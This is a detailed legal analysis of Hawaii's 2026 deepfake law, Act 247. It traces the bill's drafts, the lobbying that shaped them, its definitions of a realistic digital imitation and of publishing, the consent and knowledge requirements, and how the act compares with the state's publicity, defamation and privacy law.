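# Hawaii's 2026 deepfake law (House Bill 2137, Act 247): who can sue, for what, and how it compares with other states

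## What the law is and what victims could do before it

Act 247 is a Hawaii statute on deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. It took effect on July 14, 2026, and gives the person imitated a right to sue. The enacted text, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prohibits knowingly publishing a "realistic digital imitation" of an identifiable individual without that individual's express written permission if the imitation appears in connection with an advertisement, causes harm, or is used to commit fraud, defamation, harassment or another criminal act. The law exempts parody, satire, commentary, criticism, scholarship, political and educational expression, illustrations for news stories, documentary or biographical portrayals, and advertisements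 for any of these. It also exempts newspapers, television stations, streaming services and other carriers (media that distribute other people's content) to the extent that they only pass that content on.

The person imitated may sue, and so may that person's estate for up to ten years after the death. A court can order the publisher to remove the imitation or stop distributing it. It can also award up to $25,000 per advertisement or actual damages (money for losses the plaintiff proves, including injury to reputation and emotional distress), punitive damages where the plaintiff proves malice, and reasonable attorneys' fees. The state attorney general may also sue, but only for an injunction or other equitable relief, and only where distribution involves "broad public interest or widespread harm". Act 247 contains no criminal penalty, so prosecutors would have to charge any fraud or harassment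 under other Hawaii laws.

Descriptions of the law from the time of its signing are less precise than the statute. The Hawaii Office of the Governor's *Gov. Green Signs Legislation to Support Kūpuna Care and Strengthen AI Protection* (2026) puts the ceiling at $25,000 "per piece of content", but the statute ties that amount to advertisements. Hawaii Public Radio's *Green approves bills that cracks down on artificial intelligence* describes victims "falsely portrayed in photos or videos", but the statute defines a digital imitation as a portrayal "in a sound recording or audiovisual work", so it is unclear whether still photographs are covered.

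### From House Bill 2137 to Act 247

A Hawaii bill keeps the same number from introduction to signature, even when its text changes. When a House committee amends a bill, the new text becomes House Draft 1 (H.D. 1), and the next House amendment produces H.D. 2. Senate committees number their own versions S.D. 1, S.D. 2 and so on. If the two chambers cannot agree, a conference committee with members from both writes a conference draft (C.D.). The labels accumulate, so the full name of the bill that Governor Josh Green signed is H.B. 2137, H.D. 3, S.D. 2, C.D. 1. Only C.D. 1 is law, but a court unsure of a phrase in it can look at the earlier drafts to see what the legislature added and removed.

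The drafts also contain placeholder effective dates, which the conference committee replaced with a real date. The Hawaii House Committee on Economic Development & Technology changed the date to July 1, 3000, "to encourage further discussion" (*Stand. Com. Rep. No. 152-26*, 2026). The Senate drafts use January 1, 2077.

Civil Beat's *HB 2137* (2026), a legislative tracking page from the Honolulu news organization, reproduces all seven versions of the bill. The table gives their main differences. Every date except the first is when the committees reported that draft.

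| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced | January 28 | Bans creating, publishing or distributing an imitation; requires an AI label; allows up to $50,000 per violation in addition to actual damages; regulates "synthetic performers" in advertising in a separate Part II |
| H.D. 1 | February 11 | Exempts newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services and similar media |
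| H.D. 2 | February 20 | Bans only publishing; replaces "likely to cause harm" with "causes legally cognizable harm"; drops the exemptions for media and for artistic or educational use |
| H.D. 3 | March 6 | Restores an exemption for labeled artistic or educational use |
| S.D. 1 | March 30 | Lowers the $50,000 to $25,000 per advertisement and makes it an alternative to actual damages; excludes carriers |
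| S.D. 2 | April 10 | Ties the definition of an imitation to sound recordings and audiovisual works; exempts documentary and biographical portrayals |
| C.D. 1 | April 29 | Removes the labeling duty and all of Part II; takes effect on approval |

Two of these steps shaped the law most. On January 30, two days after the bill's introduction, a federal court blocked Hawaii's 2024 law on election deepfakes. The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026), written for a hearing on February 18, reviewed House Bill 2137 clause by clause in light of that ruling. H.D. 2 followed much of the advice, including the department's wording for the definition of "publish". The conference committee made the other large change at the end, when it removed two provisions of the introduced bill. One had required a visible or audible AI label on imitations.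 The other had set fines for advertisers who failed to disclose a synthetic performer, an AI-made figure whom viewers would not recognize as any real person. That left a law enforced mainly by victims themselves, with the attorney general as a backup.

The bill's supporters included the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the University of Hawaii faculty union and the state's Commission on the Status of Women. The Motion Picture Association and three technology trade groups opposed it at various stages. On May 6 the Senate passed C.D. 1 by 25 votes to none, and the House passed it with four members against. Green signed it on July 14 together with Act 248, which regulates AI companion chatbots.

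Act 247 adds a new chapter to the Hawaii Revised Statutes, the state's code, but does not number it. The act directs only that the chapter "be appropriately designated". Its sections run from "-1" (definitions) to "-5" (application), each with a blank in front for the code's editors to fill in the chapter number.

### The publicity statute

People in Hawaii already had some protection against AI imitation before July 2026. The closest thing to a deepfake claim was the state's right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of their name, voice and likeness. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Act 28* (2009) put this right into statute, and it is now chapter 482P of the code, *Publicity Rights*. Under that chapter, every individual has a property right in their name, voice, signature and likeness, whether or not they are famous or ever made money from them. The right passes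 to heirs and lasts seventy years after death.

A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant used one of those attributes without the express or implied consent of the right's owner. The use must also have been in advertising, in fund-raising, or in goods, merchandise or services that enter commerce in Hawaii. A defendant can be liable even without seeking a profit.

The damages section, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Infringement of right*, makes the infringer liable for the greater of $10,000 or the plaintiff's actual damages, plus any profits from the infringement that the damages do not already cover. Each use counts as one infringement, no matter how many copies circulate. Courts can also issue injunctions and order the destruction of infringing material. The winning side, whether plaintiff or defendant, may recover its legal fees.

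None of these provisions mentions AI, but much of their language fits deepfakes. "Likeness" covers any "recognizable representation of an individual's face or body", which would seem to include a synthetic face that people recognize. "Voice" is not defined, so a defendant could argue that a cloned voice is not the person's voice. The old statute already offered a usable remedy for fake celebrity endorsements, and in some respects it is still better than Act 247. Its $10,000 is a minimum, while Act 247 sets a maximum. It also clearly covers still photographs, and the plaintiff does not have to show that the imitation would fool anyone.

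A claim under chapter 482P fails if the deepfake has no commercial use. For example, a former student might post AI-made audio in which a school principal appears to make racist remarks, without selling or advertising anything or asking for donations. The principal may lose her job over the recording and still have no claim.

### Defamation and the privacy torts

The principal could sue for defamation. In *Gold v. Harrison* (1998), the Hawaii Supreme Court listed what a plaintiff must show: a false and defamatory statement about the plaintiff, an unprivileged publication to a third party, at least negligence by the publisher, and either special harm or a type of statement that requires no proof of such harm. A public figure must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A convincing fake recording of the principal making racist remarks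 should meet this test, because it amounts to a false claim that she made them.

Defamation law works less well against fakes that distress people without damaging their reputation. Suppose a stranger turns a widower's photograph into a video of him weeping and speaking to his dead wife, and posts it to collect views. The video is false and may distress him badly, but it does not defame him, because people don't think less of a man for grieving. Act 247 lists emotional distress as a form of harm separate from reputational injury, so he would have a case on that ground.

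Privacy law comes closer to his situation. American courts generally recognize four privacy torts: intrusion on seclusion, publicity given to private facts, false light, and appropriation of name or likeness. Intrusion fits poorly because someone who works from public photographs has not pried into anything, and so does publicity given to private facts, because an invented scene discloses no fact. False light covers publicity that portrays a person in a false and highly offensive way, and it might help the widower if a jury found the video offensive enough. Hawaii recognizes appropriation at common law alongside the statute, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Hawaii*.

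A voice actor might still lack a good remedy under any of these laws. Say a publisher clones her voice to narrate an audiobook. The narration is competent and inoffensive, which rules out defamation and false light. Chapter 482P exempts literary works and sound recordings unless they falsely claim the person's endorsement. She could still sue for common-law appropriation, but she would have to prove her loss, with no statutory minimum, and would ordinarily pay her own lawyer even if she won. Under Act 247, "the misappropriation of identity for commercial gain" counts as harm, and a successful plaintiff can recover attorney's fees.

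Sexual deepfakes were a partial exception to this patchwork. A Hawaii criminal statute and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act already covered them, but these laws are aimed at offenders and platforms, not at compensating victims.

In its findings for Act 247, the legislature wrote that federal law "leaves broad gaps in consumer and reputational protection". The findings did not mention Hawaii's publicity statute (chapter 482P) or the state's own torts, which already covered much of that gap. State law mainly left uncovered imitations that hurt someone without selling anything or defaming anyone, and synthetic performances in works that the publicity statute exempts.

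### The proposal to amend the publicity statute instead

The 2026 legislature had a simpler option. Senate Bill 2076, introduced a week before House Bill 2137, would have added AI deepfakes to the definition of "likeness" in chapter 482P and left the rest of the chapter unchanged. According to LegiPlex's *Hawaii 2026 Regular Session* (2026), House Bill 2607 proposed much the same.

The Senate Committee on Labor and Technology heard the Senate bill on January 30 and rewrote it. According to its report, *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2113* (2026), the members replaced "artificial intelligence deepfake" with "digital replica", the term that other states' publicity laws and the proposed federal NO FAKES Act use for a computer-made likeness or voice of a real person. They wrote the definition to exclude ordinary music remixing and mastering. They also defined "voice" to include a simulation, which would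 have settled the doubt about voice clones.

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association that opposed the bill, also wanted the publicity law amended instead. In a letter to the first House committee on February 5, and again twelve days later, it asked members to drop House Bill 2137 and amend the publicity law to meet the bill's objectives. It argued partly that the bill would be inconsistent with existing law, which awarded the larger of actual damages or $10,000, while the bill then allowed up to $50,000 per violation "for similar conduct". The comparison is a little unfair, since $10,000 is a minimum and $50,000 a maximum, but the concern about two statutes setting different amounts for the same act was sound. Performers saw the higher figure as the point of the bill. SAG-AFTRA Hawaii Local (2026), which represents more than 1,400 actors, recording artists and media professionals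 in the state, argued at the same hearing that a company able to deepfake a local performer has less reason to hire one.

Senate Bill 2076 went no further than its first committee. Civil Beat's *SB 2076* (2026) lists the bill as failed and shows that its last action was a February 6 referral to the Senate's commerce and judiciary committees. The same two committees advanced House Bill 2137 in April. The Chamber of Progress therefore did not get its main request, but a later draft, S.D. 1, addressed two of its complaints by reducing the $50,000 and adding a clause that preserves Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others.

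The amendment would have done some things better than Act 247. Its definition of a digital replica expressly included images, and a plaintiff would have had the $10,000 minimum and a share of the infringer's profits. But it changed only the definitions, not the section that confines infringement to goods, advertising and fund-raising, so neither the principal nor the widower would have gained a claim. To meet the objectives of House Bill 2137, as the Chamber of Progress suggested, the legislature would have had to rewrite the infringement section too, which would have made the amendment hardly simpler than a new chapter.

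### The 62 percent finding

The legislature justified the Act partly by finding that detection rates for deepfakes are "as low as sixty-two per cent even among experts". That sentence was in the bill as first printed and stayed the same in every later draft. No version cites a source for the figure, and neither do the three House committee reports.

The source of the figure is unclear. At least three published results match it, and none of them measured experts. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) showed 280 online participants a random sequence of real and AI-generated faces, and the participants labeled 62 percent correctly, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, reported 62 percent across some 287,000 judgments by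 more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. A 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues pooled 56 studies and found 62 percent for audio and 55.5 percent overall.

Newer work finds similar accuracy among ordinary people, with large differences between media. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who listened to short clips in an online game and decided whether each was real or fake. The listeners were right 68.7 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell to 61.3 percent on fakes from commercial voice services, which are the easiest for a wrongdoer to obtain. On genuine recordings, they were right 64.1 percent of the time, down from 72.7 percent for a similar group in 2021, because people had become more inclined to call real speech fake.

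The study also offers a rough check on the words "even among experts". Listeners who gave themselves the top score for computer skill had a median accuracy of 72 percent, against about 67 percent for everyone else. The advantage is small, and rating oneself highly in a web game is very different from having forensic training. Still, the result does not support the idea that specialists' accuracy is as low as 62 percent.

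The legislature's figure may overstate how well people can spot fakes in still pictures. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 2,203 undergraduates each rated 200 faces, half of them synthetic, and a second study with videos. People did no better than chance on the photographs and were right about two-thirds of the time on the videos, according to the University of Florida's summary, *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026). Act 247's definition may not cover still pictures, even though people were easier to fool with them than with videos.

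## What counts as a realistic digital imitation

Act 247 covers a deepfake only if it meets the law's definitions of "digital imitation" and "realistic". The Hawaii State Legislature defined a digital imitation as a "highly realistic AI-generated depiction, audio, or video". It must draw on the identifying characteristics of "an actual, particular individual" and portray the voice, face or likeness of that person. The portrayal must also be part of a "sound recording or audiovisual work", and the person must not have performed or appeared in that work. To be realistic, the imitation must be so lifelike that a reasonable person would believe it is authentic.

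A cloned singing voice easily fits the definition. Suppose a producer trains a voice model on a Honolulu singer's albums and releases a new song in her voice without asking her. The song is an AI-generated sound recording that draws only on her voice, and she did not sing on it. If ordinary listeners would think she was singing, it is a realistic digital imitation. Most of the harder cases come from limits that the legislature added between February and April.

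### How the definition narrowed

H.D. 2, the Hawaii State Legislature's February draft, covered audio, video and other depictions that were "AI-generated or computer-synthesized", provided that they realistically appeared to show an actual person. Two industry groups supplied most of the wording that replaced it.

| Draft | How someone made the imitation | Link to a real person | What it portrays | Where it appears |
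|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.D. 2 | With AI or by other computer synthesis | "Realistically appears to portray" an actual individual | Voice, face, likeness or performance | No limit |
| S.D. 1 | With AI | Derives from, or is based on, a particular individual's identifying characteristics | Voice, face, likeness or performance | No limit |
| S.D. 2 and C.D. 1 | With AI | Derives from, or is based on, a particular individual's identifying characteristics | Voice, face or likeness | A sound recording or audiovisual work in which the individual did not perform or appear |

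Two trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology and communications companies, objected in a March 23 letter that the definition "could capture mere similarity". The letter is in the same hearing packet as testimony from the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General. The groups proposed the language about a particular individual's identifying characteristics, and CCIA's markup of the bill also added the words "highly realistic". The Senate Committee on Labor and Technology put both changes into S.D. 1. Its report, the Hawaii Senate's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3355* (2026), cites the groups' complaint that the bill was too broad and vague. The report describes the new definitions only as clarifications and does not explain why "computer-synthesized" was removed.

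The ending came from the Motion Picture Association (MPA), whose members include Netflix, Disney and the other large studios. In a letter for an April 2 hearing, the MPA asked the Senate to delete "performance" and add the requirement of a sound recording or audiovisual work. The letter is in the packet that opens with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). The MPA said its amendments would protect filmmakers' First Amendment rights but gave no reason for this wording. Two Senate committees adopted the wording, changing only a comma.

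The new ending closely resembles part of the federal NO FAKES bill. A month earlier, the MPA, the Recording Industry Association of America and SAG-AFTRA had sent the 2025 text of that bill to a House committee, in the same packet as Chaine's *Testimony in SUPPORT of HB2137 HD2, Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The federal definition also includes images, transmissions, and real recordings that someone has "materially altered", all of which the MPA's version left out. NO FAKES is still a bill. A Senate committee reported a new version, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, in June, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked the measure on the floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

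### Fakes made without AI

Act 247's definition of AI fits decision-making software better than voice or video generators. It describes a system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" and uses "model inference to formulate opinions for information or action". Congress used nearly the same words in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, but the federal text has "options" where Hawaii's has "opinions". This is probably a copying error, and it appears in every draft from H.D. 2 onward. A defendant could argue that a voice-cloning model is not covered because it forms no opinions, but this argument should fail because the chapter would then cover hardly any AI imitations.

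Act 247 excludes some convincing fakes because it requires the use of AI. If an effects artist used conventional editing tools to put a councilmember's face on another man's body, frame by frame, the act would not cover the result, even though it would be no less harmful to the councilmember. H.D. 2 would have covered it as "computer-synthesized".

Few people would now make a face swap by hand, and much editing software has AI features built in, so lawyers are more likely to argue over proof that AI was used. The councilmember has only the finished video, so his lawyer would need to obtain the artist's project files in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. Even with those files, the statute does not specify how much AI use is enough. If the artist did the swap by hand and used an AI tool only to match the skin tones, it seems hard to call the video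 "AI-generated."

The definition does not cover human impersonators. If a car dealer hires a mimic to imitate a well-known newscaster in a radio commercial, the newscaster has no claim under Act 247, though she might have one under the older publicity statute. If the dealer's agency uses software to convert the mimic's recording into her voice, the commercial meets the definition, even if it sounds identical to the unconverted version, because it is now AI-generated audio based on her identifying characteristics.

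### Resemblance and style

Invented faces illustrate CCIA's worry about "mere similarity." A furniture store in Hilo might generate a saleswoman for its video advertisements who happens to look like a local nurse. Under H.D. 2, the nurse could have argued that the saleswoman realistically appeared to portray her. Act 247 requires her to show that the face is derived from or based on her characteristics, so a coincidental resemblance is not enough.

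She might reply that image models learn from enormous collections of photographs, which could include hers. That argument is weak because the phrase "actual, particular individual" requires a link to her, not to faces in general. Her case would be much stronger if the store had uploaded her picture or typed her name into the generator. The store's instructions and reference images would therefore be the most important evidence, and again the defendant holds them. CCIA thanked the Senate for this change, among others, when it moved from opposing the bill to a neutral position on April 2.

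Removing the word "performance" matters mostly to artists. If the producer's AI song had copied the Honolulu singer's phrasing and ornaments but used a different voice, she could have argued under H.D. 2 that it imitated her performance. A hula dancer could have made the same argument if an animated figure with someone else's face and body copied her way of moving. S.D. 1 removed the word from the definition of "realistic", and S.D. 2 removed it from the definition of a digital imitation. The legislature's findings still list "performance" among the things that deepfakes imitate, but a finding cannot restore a word that the legislature removed from the definition.

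### Labeled fakes

The reasonable-person test is objective, so a plaintiff does not have to produce anyone who was fooled, and evidence that one credulous viewer was fooled would not be enough. Research on how often ordinary people mistake cloned voices for real ones would help a plaintiff, since the test does not assume a listener with forensic training.

It is less clear whether the definition covers a fake that its publisher labels as fake. Suppose the stranger who made the video of the widower talking to his dead wife had stamped "AI-generated" on it. A reasonable person who read the stamp would not believe the video was authentic, so under the plain words of the definition it may not be "realistic", even though the widower could be just as distressed by it.

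The drafting history suggests that an AI label does not stop a video from being a realistic digital imitation. S.D. 2 still required a label on realistic digital imitations published without consent, which would make little sense if the label took the video outside the definition. The drafters seem to have assumed that realism depends on the voice or picture itself, not on the notice attached to it. The conference committee later deleted the labeling duty, but *Conference Committee Rep. No. 65-26* (Hawaii Legislature, 2026) lists no change to the definition of "realistic".

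The NO FAKES bill expressly rules out a disclaimer as a defense. Act 247 doesn't address disclaimers, so a court could treat a label as one of the facts that a reasonable person would take into account. The label's size and position would then matter a great deal. A caption below the video, or a spoken notice at the end, leaves most of the video just as lifelike. A large mark across every frame gives the publisher a much better argument. Anyone who crops out the mark and reposts the video has published an unlabeled imitation, even if the first publisher labeled it.

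### Real recordings with altered speech

Many deepfakes start from a genuine video. Suppose a hotel manager records a safety briefing, and a former employee uses AI to change her words and lip movements so that she seems to admit hiding a food-poisoning outbreak. The rest of the video, including the room and most of her face and movement, is real.

The former employee will point to the end of the definition, which requires a work in which the individual "did not actually perform or appear". The manager did appear in the video. The former employee can add that the NO FAKES bill has a separate clause for a recording in which the person really performed but someone has changed its "fundamental character". The federal drafters would not have needed that clause if the ordinary definition already covered such recordings, and Hawaii's version omits it. He might also stress that the statute says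 "AI-generated", not "AI-altered".

The manager's best reply is that the altered video is a different work from the briefing she recorded, and that she never gave the performance in it. Act 247's exemptions give her some support because they apply to content "generated or altered by artificial intelligence", and there would be little reason to exempt altered content if the chapter did not cover it. The law's purpose also supports her, since a deepfake statute that excluded lip-synced video would miss one of the most obvious ways to make someone appear to say something they never said.

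A court would probably accept the manager's reading, but a defendant could use the comparison with NO FAKES to make a serious argument against it. The legislature could have removed the doubt by adding ten words to the definition.

### Still photographs

The biggest uncertainty in the definition is whether it covers a single picture. Suppose someone posts an AI-generated photograph of a bookkeeper slipping cash from a till into her bag, and her employer fires her. The picture uses her face and a reasonable person would believe it, but the definition requires a "sound recording or audiovisual work", and a single picture may not be either.

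In ordinary usage, a photograph is neither of these. Act 247 does not define the two terms, so a court would probably look to federal copyright law, where both have settled meanings. The Copyright Act defines audiovisual works as "a series of related images" intended to be shown with a machine such as a projector, together with any accompanying sounds. That definition covers a silent film but not a single picture, and the Act puts photographs in a different category, with paintings and sculptures.

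Comparison with the federal NO FAKES bill also suggests that Hawaii's definition excludes still images. The federal bill lists "image" separately, between sound recordings and audiovisual works, which suggests that its drafters did not think an audiovisual work included a still. The end of Hawaii's definition uses the other two terms but omits "image". This is good evidence of what the words mean, but weaker evidence of what the senators intended. The federal text went to a House committee, and nothing in the Senate reports shows that the members who adopted the MPA's wording compared the two. But the legislature had recognized the issue elsewhere in the same session, when the Senate's rewrite of the rival publicity bill, Senate Bill 2076, expressly included images.

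The bookkeeper could start with the word "depiction", which the statute lists beside "audio" and "video". Courts try not to read a statute in a way that makes one of its words redundant. But "depiction" would not be quite redundant even if every visual imitation had to be part of a video, because a computer-made face inserted into a real film is a depiction within an audiovisual work and not a video in its own right.

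She might also argue that, grammatically, the phrase about recordings limits only "likeness", the word just before it, and not "face", so the definition would still cover a fake photograph of her face. But a sound recording can portray a voice and not a face or a body, so the phrase has to apply to "voice" as well, and therefore to "face", which comes between "voice" and the phrase.

Other parts of the act are easier to read as covering photographs. It exempts carriers such as newspapers, magazines and transit advertisements, which mostly carry still pictures, and its exemption for news reporting covers content used "to illustrate a story". But both provisions are older than the ending. H.D. 2 already had the news exemption, and its rules on synthetic performers had the same list of media. Newspapers also publish video online, and buses and stations have video screens, so both provisions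 would still have a purpose if the act left photographs out.

The bookkeeper has a stronger argument from S.D. 2, the draft that introduced the new ending. That draft also kept a rule that labels must be "visible for video depictions or images", so on the narrow reading, the senators left a labeling rule for images in a chapter that did not cover them. The Hawaii Senate's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3740* (2026) says that the two committees inserted the ending "to clarify" the definition, and it does not mention excluding photographs. If the committees had meant to exclude a whole class of deepfakes, they would probably have said so.

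That argument has limits too. The same report uses "clarify" for an amendment that removed the need to prove the publisher knew there was no consent, which was plainly a change of substance. The reference to images may be a leftover, because it had been in the labeling rule since at least H.D. 2. The conference committee then deleted the whole rule, so the enacted text no longer refers to images.

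The law's stated purpose helps her in general terms, because the findings mention identity theft, cyberbullying and non-consensual pornography, all of which people can commit with photographs. Some of the legislative history is narrower. When a House committee approved H.D. 2, it gave the example of companies misusing digital imitations of people in "commercials or films" (Hawaii House of Representatives, *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 689-26*, 2026).

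Official and press summaries are the weakest evidence. The Hawaii Office of the Governor wrote of "fabricated images", which could equally mean moving images. Hawaii Public Radio mentioned photos, but both summaries appeared after the legislature had voted, so a court has little reason to rely on either to interpret a disputed phrase.

On balance, the text favors the narrower reading, under which a still photograph alone is not a digital imitation. The broader reading is also plausible, mainly because of the labeling rule in S.D. 2, and only a Hawaii court can settle the question. Until one does, a lawyer for someone like the bookkeeper would be unwise to rely on Act 247 alone. The bookkeeper could sue for defamation, because the picture falsely shows her stealing. Excluding still photographs would be more serious for people whose faces appear in fake nude photographs, who would have to rely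 mainly on the separate laws on sexual images.

Under the narrow reading, protection would also depend on the format of the post. If the person who attacked the bookkeeper had made several fake pictures and posted them as a slideshow with music, the slideshow would be an audiovisual work even under the copyright definition, because it would be a series of related images with sound. A video that zooms slowly across the one photograph would probably qualify too. A judge who found it absurd to protect her from the slideshow but not from the photograph might therefore read the definition more broadly.

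## When publishing an imitation is unlawful

Under Act 247, a person can be liable for knowingly publishing a realistic digital imitation of someone, but not for making one. The individual imitated must be identifiable and must not have consented in writing. The imitation must also meet at least one of three conditions, or triggers: use in connection with an advertisement, harm, or use to commit a wrong such as fraud.

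The legislature rewrote most of this wording between January and April 2026.

| Draft | Conduct and knowledge | Advertising trigger | Harm trigger | Wrongdoing trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced, H.D. 1 | Knowingly creating, publishing or distributing | Commercial transaction or advertisement | "Likely to cause harm" | Fraud, defamation, harassment or "other unlawful acts" |
| H.D. 2, H.D. 3 | Knowingly publishing | Commercial transaction or advertisement | "Causes legally cognizable harm" | Fraud, defamation, harassment or "other unlawful acts" |
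| S.D. 1 | Knowingly publishing, and knowing that the individual did not consent | Advertisement | Causes one of four listed harms | Fraud, defamation, harassment or "other criminal acts" |
| S.D. 2, C.D. 1 | Knowingly publishing | Advertisement | "Causes harm" | Fraud, defamation, harassment or "other criminal acts" |

The first two drafts also had a fourth trigger, for an imitation that "falsely implies endorsement or authorship".

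### Release to the public

The Hawaii State Legislature defined "publish" to mean "display, present, or release to the public", or to cause someone else to do so. That last part covers a car dealer who pays an agency to run a fake commercial, and probably someone who makes a fake and gives it to a friend to post.

The introduced bill went much further. It banned creating or distributing an imitation, and it defined "distribute" as conveying information "by any means". The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General advised dropping both verbs on constitutional grounds. The act bans only publishing, so someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it private, or who only threatens to release one, has not broken it.

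Some of the bill's supporters may have missed the change. Imua Alliance, a Hawaii organization that helps survivors of sexual exploitation, testified that perpetrators "create or threaten to create" sexual fakes to extort and control victims. In its letter, which is in the same packet as Chaine's March 2 testimony, the group praised the bill for making it unlawful to "create or distribute" an imitation, although H.D. 2 had already deleted both words. It repeated that description a month later.

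A scam phone call probably falls outside the definition too. Suppose a man clones a college student's voice from her online videos, calls her grandmother and begs in that voice for bail money, and the grandmother sends $9,000. This is fraud, which the legislature's findings name as one of the dangers of deepfakes, but the man played the voice to one listener, not the public. The student could argue that "to the public" applies only to "release", so that presenting an imitation to anyone is enough. The drafting history is against her, since the attorney general's department proposed the definition partly in response to a federal judge's objection that the state's election deepfake law could reach a direct message to a single person.

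The police could still pursue the caller for theft. If he had instead recorded a message in the mayor's voice and used an autodialer to play it to 20,000 households, he would almost certainly have released it to the public, and the mayor could sue.

It is harder to say whether a group chat counts as "the public". For example, one of forty nursing students in a chat might post an AI-made video in which a classmate seems to boast of stealing painkillers from a hospital ward. Act 247 does not define "the public", and defamation law would not help to define it, because in defamation a statement to one other person counts as publication.

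A court could borrow a test from privacy or copyright law. The privacy tort of publicity given to private facts usually requires that the defendant told the public at large, or so many people that the matter was substantially certain to become public knowledge. Copyright law is looser and treats a performance as public if a substantial number of people from outside a normal circle of family and friends are gathered. The classmate might meet the copyright test, since forty students on a course are not all friends, but she would have difficulty meeting the privacy test.

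An invitation-only chat of that size is probably private, though a court could go either way. A student who copies the video to an open Instagram account has clearly published it, and the original poster may have caused that publication if he urged the others to spread it. Whether or not he did, the classmate could sue the original poster for defamation. If the video were sexual, he might also have committed a crime under a 2021 Hawaii law. MultiState, a government-relations firm, quotes that law as covering anyone who "creates or discloses" such a fake with intent to harm the person substantially.

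### An identifiable person who has not consented in writing

The imitated person must be "identifiable", which the act does not define. The person does not have to be famous or named in the publication. If a fake video shows a Kona dentist's face and her patients recognize her, that should be enough, as it generally is in defamation law.

The requirement that a person be identifiable in an imitation is separate from the rule that the imitation must derive from a particular person's characteristics. A game studio might train a voice model on one actor's recordings and then alter the pitch and accent until nobody who knows her could recognize her. The voice would still derive from her even though she is not identifiable in it.

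Consent means "express, written permission" from the person or an authorized representative. This is stricter than Hawaii's older publicity statute, which accepts implied consent. If a restaurant owner tells a filmmaker over lunch that he may clone her voice for a commercial, she has not consented under the act, even if both agree that she said it. An email or a text message should be enough, because the definition does not require a signature.

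Beyond that, the act does little to protect people from signing away too much. It has no equivalent of the rules in the 2025 text of the federal NO FAKES bill, which would require a signed license with a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. The bill would also limit a living adult's license to ten years and require a court to approve a minor's, with exceptions for union agreements. Suppose a model signed a release in 2019 that let a Waikiki resort use her "image and likeness in any media", and the resort now builds a talking digital double from the old photographs. She can argue that she agreed to the use of photographs, not to speech she never uttered, but the act does not say how specific a permission must be. A court would probably decide the dispute by interpreting the contract.

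### What the publisher must know

Through H.D. 3, the bill banned knowingly publishing an imitation "without that individual's consent". TechNet and CCIA proposed limiting liability to publishers who knew that consent was missing, and the Senate Committee on Labor and Technology added that requirement in S.D. 1. The groups' markup is in the March 23 packet, which also contains testimony from the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General.

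The new standard lasted less than a month. The state's Commission on the Status of Women asked the next two committees to restore the House wording, to prevent "loopholes for unauthorized use". Its letter is in the April packet from the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General. At the same hearing, CCIA (2026) asked the senators to keep the new standard, calling it "a vital improvement" because it aimed the bill at people who exploit others maliciously. The senators adopted the commission's wording in S.D. 2, and the conference committee kept it.

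The difference matters most to businesses that buy content from others. A bakery might commission a radio commercial from a freelance producer who clones an actor's voice and says the actor has signed a release. If no release exists, the bakery has knowingly published an imitation without consent. S.D. 1 would have excused the bakery, but under Act 247 it is liable to the actor and can only try to recover the money from the producer. An advertiser who uses a cloned voice would be wise to ask for a copy of the release.

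Removing that requirement did not settle whether a publisher must know that the recording is fake. A parent might hear the AI-made audio in which a school principal appears to make racist remarks and repost it to a neighborhood page with 3,000 followers. She would know that she was posting the recording but believe it was genuine.

The principal would argue that "knowingly" describes only the act of publishing. The parent would answer that it covers the whole phrase "knowingly publish a realistic digital imitation", so she had to know what she was publishing. Criminal cases give her some support. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a man charged with knowingly using another person's identification had to know that it belonged to a real person. Hawaii's penal code has a similar presumption, and *All offenses defined by statute*, a section of the Hawaii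 Revised Statutes, applies the code's general provisions to offenses in other state laws. But Act 247 creates a civil claim, not an offense, so a court could use that presumption only as an analogy. The analogy also goes too far, because it would restore the requirement to know about consent that the senators removed.

The parent should still win. An imitation is "realistic" only if it would convince a reasonable person, so on the principal's reading, people could owe damages for sharing a deepfake they reasonably believed was real. Nothing in the committee reports suggests that the legislature wanted that result.

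If the principal later writes to her with proof that the recording is fake and she leaves it up, she is then knowingly displaying an imitation to the public. A victim should therefore notify reposters in writing and keep a copy of the notice.

A person who shares the recording with the caption "no idea if this is real" falls between these cases. Doubting that a recording is real is not the same as knowing it is fake, and the legislature did not add "recklessly" to the statute. A judge or jury might still infer that he knew if he had good reason to think it was fake and avoided finding out.

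### Advertisements

The advertising trigger is the easiest to prove because the plaintiff does not have to show harm. If a gym in Hilo runs a video ad in which a deepfake of a local triathlete praises its equipment, she can sue even if the ad flatters her and brings her new sponsors.

An advertisement is a message whose "primary purpose" is to promote a product, service or commercial transaction, directly or indirectly. An earlier draft, H.D. 2, covered any message that "aids, promotes, or assists" one of these, close to the wording the attorney general's department had suggested. CCIA and TechNet objected that this could cover "many common activities for users and businesses online", and proposed the "primary purpose" test that replaced it.

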